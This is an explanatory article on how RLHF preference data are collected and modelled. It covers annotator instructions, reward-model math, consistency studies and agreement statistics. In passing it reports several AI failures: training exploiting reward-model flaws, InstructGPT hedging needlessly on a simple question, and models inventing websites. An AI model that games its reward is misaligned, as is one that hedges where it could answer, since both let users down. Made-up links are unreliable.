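# Measuring helpfulness in preference data: what annotators prefer and what serves the user

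## How preference data is collected and what "helpful" means in it

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers people judged better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to train their models and to rank them. The best-known method of training on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly.

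Annotators, who are usually paid, compare responses. Users ask for help because they need it, and they are affected by the result. A developer who wants a helpful model cares about users but collects most of the data from annotators, so the data's value depends on how closely annotators' choices match what would serve users.

### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a tenant types, "My landlord hasn't returned my deposit. Write him a message." A language model's output is partly random, so a developer can run this prompt twice and get two different replies. One might be a long, formal letter that cites a housing statute and sets a deadline, and the other might be three polite lines that give the tenant's bank details and ask for a list of any deductions. An annotator reads both and picks the formal letter.

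Projects differ in how they gather such choices. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic showed workers two replies at every turn of a live conversation, which continued from the reply the worker chose. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine replies at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In both projects, training uses only the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one, with no record of the annotator's reasons. Bai and colleagues let workers mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

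The developer next fits a reward model to these pairs. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The standard recipe, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, uses the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. The model assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If the letter has score $r_A$ and the short message has score $r_B$, then

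$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the letter scores 2 and the short message scores 1, the difference is 1. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37 and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that an annotator will pick the letter 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks the letter and 1.31 if they pick the short message. Choices to which the reward model assigned a low probability therefore shift its scores the most.

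The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that replies written by their annotators averaged 0. Comparisons alone can't show whether an answer helps at all, because a bad letter that beats a worse one leaves the same kind of record as a good letter that beats a decent one.

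The scores capture annotators' choices well. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted win rates close to the actual ones. So if a high-scoring answer fails the user, the annotators' choices are a much more likely cause than the method that turned those choices into scores. This holds for answers like those in the training data, but the same team found that the scores became unreliable once training pushed them much higher.

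In the last stage the developer runs the language model on a large set of prompts, scores each reply with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In the basic version that Ouyang and colleagues used, the reward for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ gives the probability of the reply under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ gives its probability under the model before this stage. The subtracted term grows as the model drifts from its starting point, which limits how far training can exploit flaws in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues set the term's weight, $\beta$, to 0.02.

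Each round ends as soon as the reply is scored, so no tenant ever sends the letter or hears back from a landlord. If the letter cites a statute that doesn't exist, the reward is lower only to the extent that annotators tended to catch such errors.

### What the early projects told annotators

The phrase "helpful, honest and harmless", a common shorthand for what developers want from an assistant, goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). According to the paper's working notes, a helpful assistant should make a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as it can, and ask follow-up questions when it needs more information. Ideally, it should also redirect ill-informed requests, such as a request for help building a website in assembly language, a low-level programming language that hardly anyone would choose for the job.

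An appendix to the same paper sets a much higher standard, under which a helpful assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests. Askell and colleagues leave open whether "best interests" means people's preferences, their idealized preferences or their wellbeing. The request on the annotation screen, typically to pick the most helpful and honest response, did not resolve this question.

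Ouyang and colleagues gave a fuller definition in their instructions for the model's final evaluation. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps the user solve their task. For example, it should use clear language, answer the question the user meant to ask even if they asked it badly, not assume that "football" means the American game, and not ramble. For borderline cases, annotators were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task, which required them to imagine being the user.

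The project's annotators ranked helpfulness differently in the comparisons used to train the model and those used to evaluate it. When labelling the training data, they put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks.

The wording of annotators' instructions can affect how the finished model behaves. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the many factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model tends to hedge partly because they told annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

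Bai and colleagues, by contrast, mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant rather than setting out to define it, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for looser control. They chose their main workers by the quality of the conversations those workers wrote and did not screen them on their judgments.

Workers got some guidance from a linked page with worked examples. According to the page, the assistant should help as a friend or a subject expert would. Someone in a difficult personal situation may need empathy, while someone with a practical question wants a concise answer. In one example, a family wants to introduce a new dog to its cat. A reply that asks for a fuller description of the pets is friendly but delays helping. Workers should be suspicious of a reply that links to a pet-care site, because the model had no internet access and often made up websites.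 Bai and colleagues report that workers still often preferred replies with dead links. The researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful, but had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

### Four meanings of "helpful"

Across these projects the word covers at least four things, and they differ in who settles the matter and when.

| "Helpful" as | Who or what settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
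| the answer chosen in a comparison | an annotator | on reading |
| the answer the user likes | the user | on reading |
| the answer that achieves the user's goal | events | after the user acts |
| the answer the user would endorse later with full information | the user, looking back | once the consequences and the relevant facts are in |

Ouyang and colleagues' definition refers to solving the user's task, so it concerns whether the user achieves their goal. Askell and colleagues' "best interests" comes closer to what the user would later endorse. Both teams collected choices that annotators made on reading the responses. Ouyang and colleagues were aware of the gap between such choices and these definitions. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who separates instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, and explain that, for simplicity, they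 aimed at the user's inferred intention.

Which reply to the tenant counts as most helpful can depend on which meaning of "helpful" is used. The annotator chose the formal letter, which looks thorough and which an annotator has little reason to doubt. The tenant, furious after six weeks of silence, prefers a reply that agrees the landlord's conduct is outrageous and then provides a scathing message.

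Neither of these gets the money back. The landlord had lost the tenant's bank details and would have returned the deposit within days of receiving the three polite lines, which include those details.

In another kind of reply, the assistant first asks the tenant whether she left any damage and whether she will need a reference from this landlord. She did burn the worktop and will need the reference, so the assistant drafts a message offering to pay for the repair. She recovers a little less than the full deposit and keeps the landlord's goodwill. Once she knows everything, she would want to have had this reply.

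The example is invented, and for many requests the four readings agree. Someone who asks how many grams are in a pound needs the same number under all of them. The readings diverge when the outcome depends on facts missing from the text, or when the request leaves out part of what the person cares about.

Regret of this kind occurs in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found that some users sent messages the model had drafted and later wished they hadn't, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These users had liked the drafts enough to send them. The cases show that people can like a response at first and not endorse it later, but they don't show how often this happens.

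Developers can look beyond what users like at first and still rely on users' own judgment. The tenant who regrets the blistering message has changed her own mind, and no developer has to tell her that she was wrong. This answers one argument for stopping at what users like. Users know their own circumstances better than any annotator, and nobody observes what a person would endorse with full information, so a developer who aims at that may substitute its own opinions. Sharma and colleagues share part of this worry. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering them, even if it is well intended.

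### Why the annotator is usually someone else

Paid annotators can compare two answers to the same prompt on demand, following instructions the developer writes. A user ordinarily gets only one answer. Developers also need many comparisons quickly. Bai and colleagues gathered roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, and in the last phase of their project they updated their models about once a week. A developer could not work at that pace while waiting to learn, for example, which letters had got users' deposits back.

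Annotators know little about the user who wrote a prompt. OpenAI's prompts came mainly from customers trying the model on a test page called the Playground, and the team removed from the training data any prompts that contained identifying personal details. An annotator who receives a tenant's deposit request sees one line of text and nothing about the tenancy. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts that were too unclear. They acknowledge that an annotator's reading of a prompt may differ from what the user intended.

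The customer may not be the person who reads the answer. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a company that builds a product on the model may want to maximize the time people spend on its platform, which those people don't necessarily want.

Earlier in the InstructGPT project, annotators also marked whether an output was potentially harmful. The team dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. Judging whether a reply will help often requires similar speculation, yet annotators' preference ratings remained the project's main metric.

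Bai and colleagues' set-up is a partial exception, since their workers wrote the requests themselves and so knew what they meant, but they wrote them as paid work. The researchers suggested, for example, pasting in text from the internet and asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points, or asking the model to turn an angry, curse-filled email into a friendly one. A worker who follows the second suggestion doesn't have to send the email or deal with a colleague's reaction to it.

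Real users sometimes compare replies themselves. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offers a user two replies side by side. That user may well need the help requested, but still chooses before acting on either reply. Lambert lists as an open question whether judgments made as paid work carry over to end users at all.

### Human preference data in 2025 and 2026

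Developers now use several other sources of training signal, and AI feedback was an early one. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a group at Anthropic had a model compare replies for harmlessness using written principles. The project still relied on human comparisons to train its initial models for helpfulness.

A program can test whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and developers can use the result directly as the reward without relying on anyone's taste. They can also build preference pairs this way, for example by labeling a correct solution as preferred over an incorrect one. Similarly, they can prefer a reply produced under the instruction to write only in lowercase over one produced without it, and confirm the label with a few lines of code. In Lambert's view, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as when choosing the clearer of two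 explanations or the kinder of two tones.

Written standards are another source. Some are long documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which developers use to generate synthetic training data. Others are rubrics, which are shorter lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade replies to a task. Whoever writes a rubric still has to decide what helps the user.

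It is hard to tell from outside how much developers still rely on human comparisons. The most direct recent statement involving a developer's own researchers comes from Sharma and three colleagues, two of the four being at Anthropic. They write that training after the initial stage now goes well beyond human feedback, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". They mention this only as background and give no figure for its share. They add that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

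Lambert notes that companies normally don't publish the instructions they give to annotators. OpenAI published the full InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert hosts a copy he recovered. He argues that because commercial RLHF is closed, outsiders cannot trace whether a published specification shaped the data, or whether the data shaped the model's behaviour.

There is a healthy market for human judgments. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000. He also reports that Arena, which grew out of a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two models' replies, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling such comparisons to businesses. Those businesses pay for the comparisons to evaluate models, not to train them, but the judgments are of the same kind.

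If Lambert is right about when developers use preference data, human comparisons now matter most for advice, explanations, tone, and tasks such as writing a message to a landlord. For such requests, the text gives an annotator little evidence of which reply will work.

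## Whether an annotator's answer expresses a preference at all

The Bradley–Terry model treats each recorded choice as a noisy report of how much better one answer is than another. This works only if the annotator has some view about the two answers. Annotators who have no view must still choose one, and the data doesn't distinguish their choices from anyone else's.

### Between reading and clicking

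In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied how annotators arrive at a choice by blurring the text on the screen, so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The study used 1,000 pairs of replies from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. Three people judged each pair, and each of the 300 participants judged ten pairs.

Annotators often decided without reading to the end. They seldom skipped the opening words of a reply but skipped more as it went on, especially in the reply they rejected. In 54% of trials they returned to a part of the screen they had already left, most often the reply they ended up choosing. Of those who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen reply last, which suggests they were checking a decision they had already made.

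If the formal letter to the landlord cites a non-existent statute in its last paragraph, an annotator who reads only part of the letter may never see it. Comparing annotators' answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because two people who skip the same paragraph can still agree. Annotators who agreed had covered 58% of the words on average, and those who disagreed had covered 57%.

Indecision showed more clearly in how people read. Those who went back and forth between the two replies disagreed with other annotators more often, and so did slower readers. These are correlations, and the interface made people read in an unnatural way. Some people who tried it complained that it slowed them down.

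Annotators often accept a reply they rejected as the one they chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a method from psychology in which experimenters secretly swap a person's choice to see whether the person notices. Fifty annotators picked the better of two replies and then explained why. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the rejected reply under a heading that said they had selected it. In 91% of these trials, the annotators did not object. One annotator had picked a reply that connects the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. Shown the other reply, which calls Lucifer itself a planet, the annotator praised its "specific and accurate information".

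The experiment mainly undermines the explanations. A fluent written reason is weak evidence that the annotator had that reason, or any reason, when clicking. The experiment is weaker evidence against the original choices. The explanation page showed one reply with nothing to compare it to, and a paid worker who senses something odd may just carry on. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some explanations fitted the original choice better than the swapped reply. In a real project, nobody swaps the replies, so the original click goes into the data unchanged.

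### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have long faced this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often only weakly related. Many of them seemed to have no opinion. Later work by Jon Krosnick suggested that such people answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that offering them a "don't know" option changes survey results sharply.

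The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In 1971, he and Sarah Lichtenstein had already documented a sign of this called preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but give B a higher number when rating them.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF and sort annotators' responses into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In each row, one person scored the same reply more than once.

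| Type | What lies behind the response | Example | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view; the person answers because the task demands it | A stock reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Repeat the item later |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Reword the item but keep its meaning |
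| Measurement artifact | Confusion, carelessness or a badly designed task | A reply that only repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 | Change the order of presentation |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection: 63 and 85 | Passes the other tests, predicts behaviour and fits the person's related views |

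The tests share a simple logic: if a person has a preference, it should survive changes that have nothing to do with the answers. For repetition, the measure for an annotator $a$ is

$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{\text{repeated items on which } a \text{ gives the same response}}{\text{all items repeated for } a}$$

Someone who guesses between two options will score about 0.5 for consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating two scores on a 100-point scale as the same if they are within about 15 points of each other. They compute consistency across wordings and across orders in the same way.

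They don't claim that most RLHF data contain no real preferences. Choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than taking a position on an abstract political question, and when one answer is clearly better, people probably do have stable preferences. They worry about ambiguous and value-laden judgments, such as whether a reply gives good emotional support. Developers still rely on human preferences most for requests close to these.

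*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, reports a small retest from October 2026 in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same reply 68% of the time. Conditions were favourable because the prompts came from the participants' own ChatGPT histories, so they knew what they had wanted, as paid annotators usually don't. The rate was 74% when they had initially rated one reply much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better, but with so few comparisons that gap could be chance.

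Two different accounts would produce the 68%, leaving out ties for simplicity. In the first, people have a firm preference in 36% of cases and choose at random in the other 64%. Half of the random choices will match by chance, which gives 36% + 32% = 68%. In the second, people always have a mild preference and pick the favoured reply 80% of the time. The chance that two choices match is then $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

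Most clicks carry no information if the coin-flip account is right, but if people have mild preferences, every click carries some, and the Bradley–Terry model can use it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a mild but real preference can be defensible. To tell the two accounts apart, a developer would have to give the same people the same comparison many times, because a single repeat isn't enough.

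### Annotators who read "helpful" differently

An annotator can pass every consistency test and still be answering a different question from the one the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable.

In the tenant example, the annotator who values information picks the formal letter that cites the statute, the one who values support picks the reply that shares the tenant's outrage, and the one who wants something actionable picks the three polite lines with the bank details. Each would make the same choice next week, or if the request were reworded. A developer who looked only at consistency would conclude that all three are reliable and have different values.

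Annotators who choose different replies may have the same values but understand "helpful" differently. If they agreed on what the word meant, they might choose the same reply. Adapting the model to each annotator makes sense when they want different things. If they have only understood the question differently, the developer should fix the question, because a model adapted to each annotator would learn how each one interprets "helpful".

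Psychologists who build tests call this problem measurement non-invariance. To find it, researchers can check whether groups that otherwise judge alike differ on particular items, or interview annotators about how they understood the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend both but do not estimate how common the problem is in helpfulness data. There is reason to expect it, because Bai and colleagues largely left workers to decide what "helpful" meant.

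### How much inconsistency the existing datasets show

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable responses in PRISM and in *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark in which annotators in the United States scored requests from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. They searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

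The PRISM figure overstates the problem, because only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same reply to the same prompt. Nearly all the others were different replies to the same prompt, which an annotator can reasonably score differently. In 44 of the 65 pairs, the replies also came from the same model, and the two scores differed by an average of 35 points.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases into their four types: 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 had failed the same repetition test, so the researchers relied on their own reading of each exchange to sort them. When they could think of no reason to prefer one reply over another, as with a greeting, they generally recorded a non-attitude.

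The inconsistent scores could have a reason that Ghafouri and colleagues didn't see. PRISM participants scored several models' replies to a message together, so the same greeting might score well next to a poor reply and badly next to a warmer one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, they also can't say how common each type is overall.

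PluriHarms contains three pairs of requests that a single researcher judged equivalent, which makes it possible to test the effect of wording. Annotators scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That looks like a reaction to phrasing, but someone could reasonably disagree that the two requests are equivalent and find "ignoring alarms" more reckless.

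The paper's best-known result concerns what happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. According to its abstract, this flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The measure of inconsistency here is different. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$

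$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

They split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

Both headline numbers need correcting. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves, so dropping the inconsistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators and found that the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is 11%. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two counts. Some borderline prompts would also flip if a developer dropped half the annotators at random, but the paper doesn't make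 that comparison.

A more basic problem with the ratio is that a theme contains both mild and severe requests, so an annotator's scores within it can vary for good reason. Suppose one annotator scores three privacy requests of rising seriousness 80, 85 and 90, while another scores them 10, 50 and 95. If their ratings vary equally across the whole benchmark, the second annotator gets a much higher inconsistency ratio, but may be paying more attention to the content of each request. The annotators counted as consistent could include people who give every request a high score because of its topic.

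The analysis doesn't show which half was right. Removing annotators changes the labels but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. The result is also only indirect evidence about helpfulness, because PluriHarms annotators judged requests without seeing any replies.

The argument is worth keeping even without these numbers, because the greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 and the retest of people's own ChatGPT prompts both show that a single judgment can be unstable. We still don't know how unstable helpfulness judgments are in a large commercial dataset.

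### What unstable choices do to a reward model

Guesses may do little harm if the data also contain enough real preferences. Wu tested this by training two reward models on Bai and colleagues' data after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected replies in the smaller model, while halving it in the larger model required reversing 33%.

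An annotator who guesses gets the label backwards only half the time, so it takes roughly twice as many guesses as flipped labels to do the same damage. Guesses would have to make up about a third of all choices for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger. By that standard, reward models are fairly robust to guessing.

The models are much less robust when the errors fall on close calls. Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed what the models had learned. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left much of it intact. Undecided annotators would do less damage than Wu's reversal of close calls, since they would get half of them right. But a habit that pushed most annotators the wrong way on close calls could do almost as much damage.

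Averaging many judgments can give a steady result even if individual annotators waver, but it doesn't remove a habit they all share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbots' replies, split its human judgments at random into halves and compared the overall preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. The average would be just as steady if every annotator skipped the last paragraph of each reply.

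### The same answers, a different question

Developers can have annotators score two answers separately or pick the better one, and they can allow or forbid ties. An annotator with a settled preference should favor the same answer under all of these methods.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 students and 720 pairs of replies from Bai and colleagues' data. Each student scored replies one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the same replies in pairs, with the option of preferring neither. The two formats gave the same result in 60% of cases. In another 28%, the student had a preference in one format and none in the other. In the remaining 12%, the preference reversed, as in the cases Lichtenstein and Slovic described.

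Two students who judged the same pair in the same format agreed 54% of the time when scoring and 59% when comparing. Students agreed with their own judgments in the other format hardly more often than that. Some of their inconsistency must have been due to the time between the two tasks rather than the change of format, but nobody repeated a task in the same format, so the amount can't be measured.

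Of the pairs on which students differed sharply in one format, only about a quarter also divided them sharply in the other, so a developer can't assume there is a fixed set of ambiguous pairs to find and throw out. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that when people's ratings and rankings contradicted each other, the two replies' ratings were closer together than when the ratings and rankings agreed. Contradictions may therefore arise mostly where the replies are about equally good.

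Comparing replies directly can reveal distinctions that a short rating scale hides. In Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators first scored two replies on five-point scales, then chose one of six options running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". When two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

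Overall, the preferences in Wang and colleagues' data followed the difference in scores closely, with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment. Two differences between the projects probably matter. Wang and colleagues averaged several annotators' judgments, which reduces the effect of each annotator's inconsistency. Their annotators also made the comparison right after giving the scores, when they could easily remember them and choose consistently.

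The Nvidia project didn't let annotators call a tie. They could opt out only if both replies were too bad to compare, because the researchers wanted to stop them from avoiding a choice. When projects allow ties, people use them. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students preferred neither reply 20% of the time, and participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* rated the two replies about the same in 18% of their pairs.

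Annotators who don't care which reply wins still have to pick one when ties are forbidden. In the Nvidia data, annotators' preferences cancelled out on 22% of the pairs, and the team dropped those pairs. It could identify them because three to five people had judged most pairs. With one annotator per pair and no tie option, as in some older datasets, a developer would have no way to tell indifference from a strong preference.

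Asking annotators how much better one reply is than the other recovers part of this information. When Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's penalty by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, their reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. The format made little difference to the score, but RewardBench only checks whether a reward model ranks one prepared reply above another, so it doesn't show which format better predicts what helps a user.

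#### Answer order and conversation length

People can favour an option because of where it appears. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu recounts, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

Position seems to have a small effect on choices between chatbot replies, which do differ. Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The second reply also got the higher helpfulness score more often, by a similar margin, so it may simply have been better. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a slight preference for the first reply, which also appeared when students scored the replies one at a time. The cleanest evidence comes from de Langis and colleagues, who randomized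 the positions and found no bias. None of these teams showed the same person the same pair in both orders, which would test for position bias directly.

Much less is known about how judging a single reply compares with judging a whole conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, and suggest that rating replies within full conversations involves more considerations than rating a single request. But the two datasets differ in almost every other respect, and mismatched replies also affect the PRISM figure. A proper test would have people judge the same reply with and without the surrounding conversation.

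### Fatigue and the annotator's state

An annotator at the end of a long shift may choose differently from the same annotator in the morning. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out how this could affect training. They let the score of each answer depend on the annotator's state $s$, such as rested or distressed. The rate at which A beats B in the data is then an average over the states that annotators were in:

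$$\bar{p}(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A(s) - r_B(s))}}\right]$$

Suppose rested annotators have no preference between a brisk reply and a soothing one, so they pick each 50% of the time, while worn-out annotators score the soothing reply 1 point higher and pick it 73% of the time. If 40% of the judgments come from worn-out annotators, the soothing reply wins 59% of comparisons. Collecting more data under the same conditions will only make the 59% estimate more precise, and the reward model will score soothing replies higher. If annotators' states varied at random and pushed choices in no particular direction, their effects would tend to average out.

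This is a hypothesis, and the numbers in the example are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer definitions, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but report no measured effect. They point out that most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from people who label harmful content, and less from people who rank replies. Strain could carry over if the same workers do both jobs, but this hasn't been tested. The reading experiment by de Langis and colleagues can't supply the missing evidence, because a session of ten pairs per person is too short to show much about a day's work.

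For routine quality checks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5–8% of their items twice, in different sessions where possible. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could place some of those repeats early in a shift and others late to test directly whether tired annotators change their answers, and in which direction.

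## How often annotators agree and what agreement can show

Many projects give the same pair of answers to several annotators and report how often they choose the same answer, but few show an annotator the same pair twice. Developers usually treat a high rate of agreement between annotators as evidence that their data are good.

### Four ways to count agreement

Raw agreement is the share of answer pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. For larger groups, researchers average it over every pair of annotators. One weakness is that two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time.

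Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement two annotators would reach by chance given how often each picks each option, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two annotators compare a new model's replies (A) with an old model's replies (B) on 100 prompts. Each picks A 70 times, and they agree on 72 prompts. If each had picked A at random 70% of the time, they would both pick A on about 49% of prompts and both pick B on about 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is then (0.72 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.33.

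Kappa depends on what the labels stand for. Suppose the replies appeared in random positions, and a researcher records each choice as "left" or "right" instead of "new" or "old". Each annotator then picks each side about half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.44, although the choices are the same. Kappa is lower with "new" and "old" because it treats agreement expected from a shared preference for the new model as chance, even if annotators prefer that model because it is better.

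Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups in which different people judge different items. It calculates chance agreement from how often the whole group picks each option. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports, each judged by three experts from a group of 16. Raw agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43, which implies chance agreement of about 50%. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce.

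Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha works with missing judgments and lets researchers decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a five-point scale, they often square the distance between scores, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa can also count larger disagreements more heavily.

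Correcting for chance can also mislead. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether chatbots set aside a user's remembered preference when they should. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0, because annotators accepting pairs at those rates would also agree 99.5% of the time by chance.

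On another question, where the annotators' answers were more evenly split, 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985. Where kappa was 0, the annotators rejected almost nothing, so the data couldn't show whether they would agree on which items to reject, and the low kappa doesn't mean they judged badly. These annotators were checking test materials, but kappa can be low for the same reason when nearly everyone prefers one model's replies to another's.

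### Published rates

Researchers have reported annotator agreement since the early experiments on training language models with human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four texts, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they picked the better of two summaries. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately, and compared this with asking for one overall preference. In *TaP* (2025), Jin, Shen and colleagues had three doctoral students compare replies in Chinese.

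| Project | Year | Task | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | 2019 | Best of four texts | Researchers with each other | about 60% |
| | | | Researchers with workers | 38% and 46%, depending on the task |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Better of two summaries | Workers with each other | 72–73% |
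| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2022 | Replies to customers' prompts | Annotators who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| | | | A separate group of annotators | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's assistant project | 2022 | Replies in live conversations | Researchers with workers | about 63% |
| Dai and colleagues | 2023 | Replies to mostly safety-related prompts | Crowdworkers, on helpfulness alone | 69.0% |
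| | | | Crowdworkers, on safety alone | 66.5% |
| | | | Crowdworkers, on one overall preference | 61.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | 2025 | Replies in Chinese, ties allowed | Three doctoral students | 77–80% |
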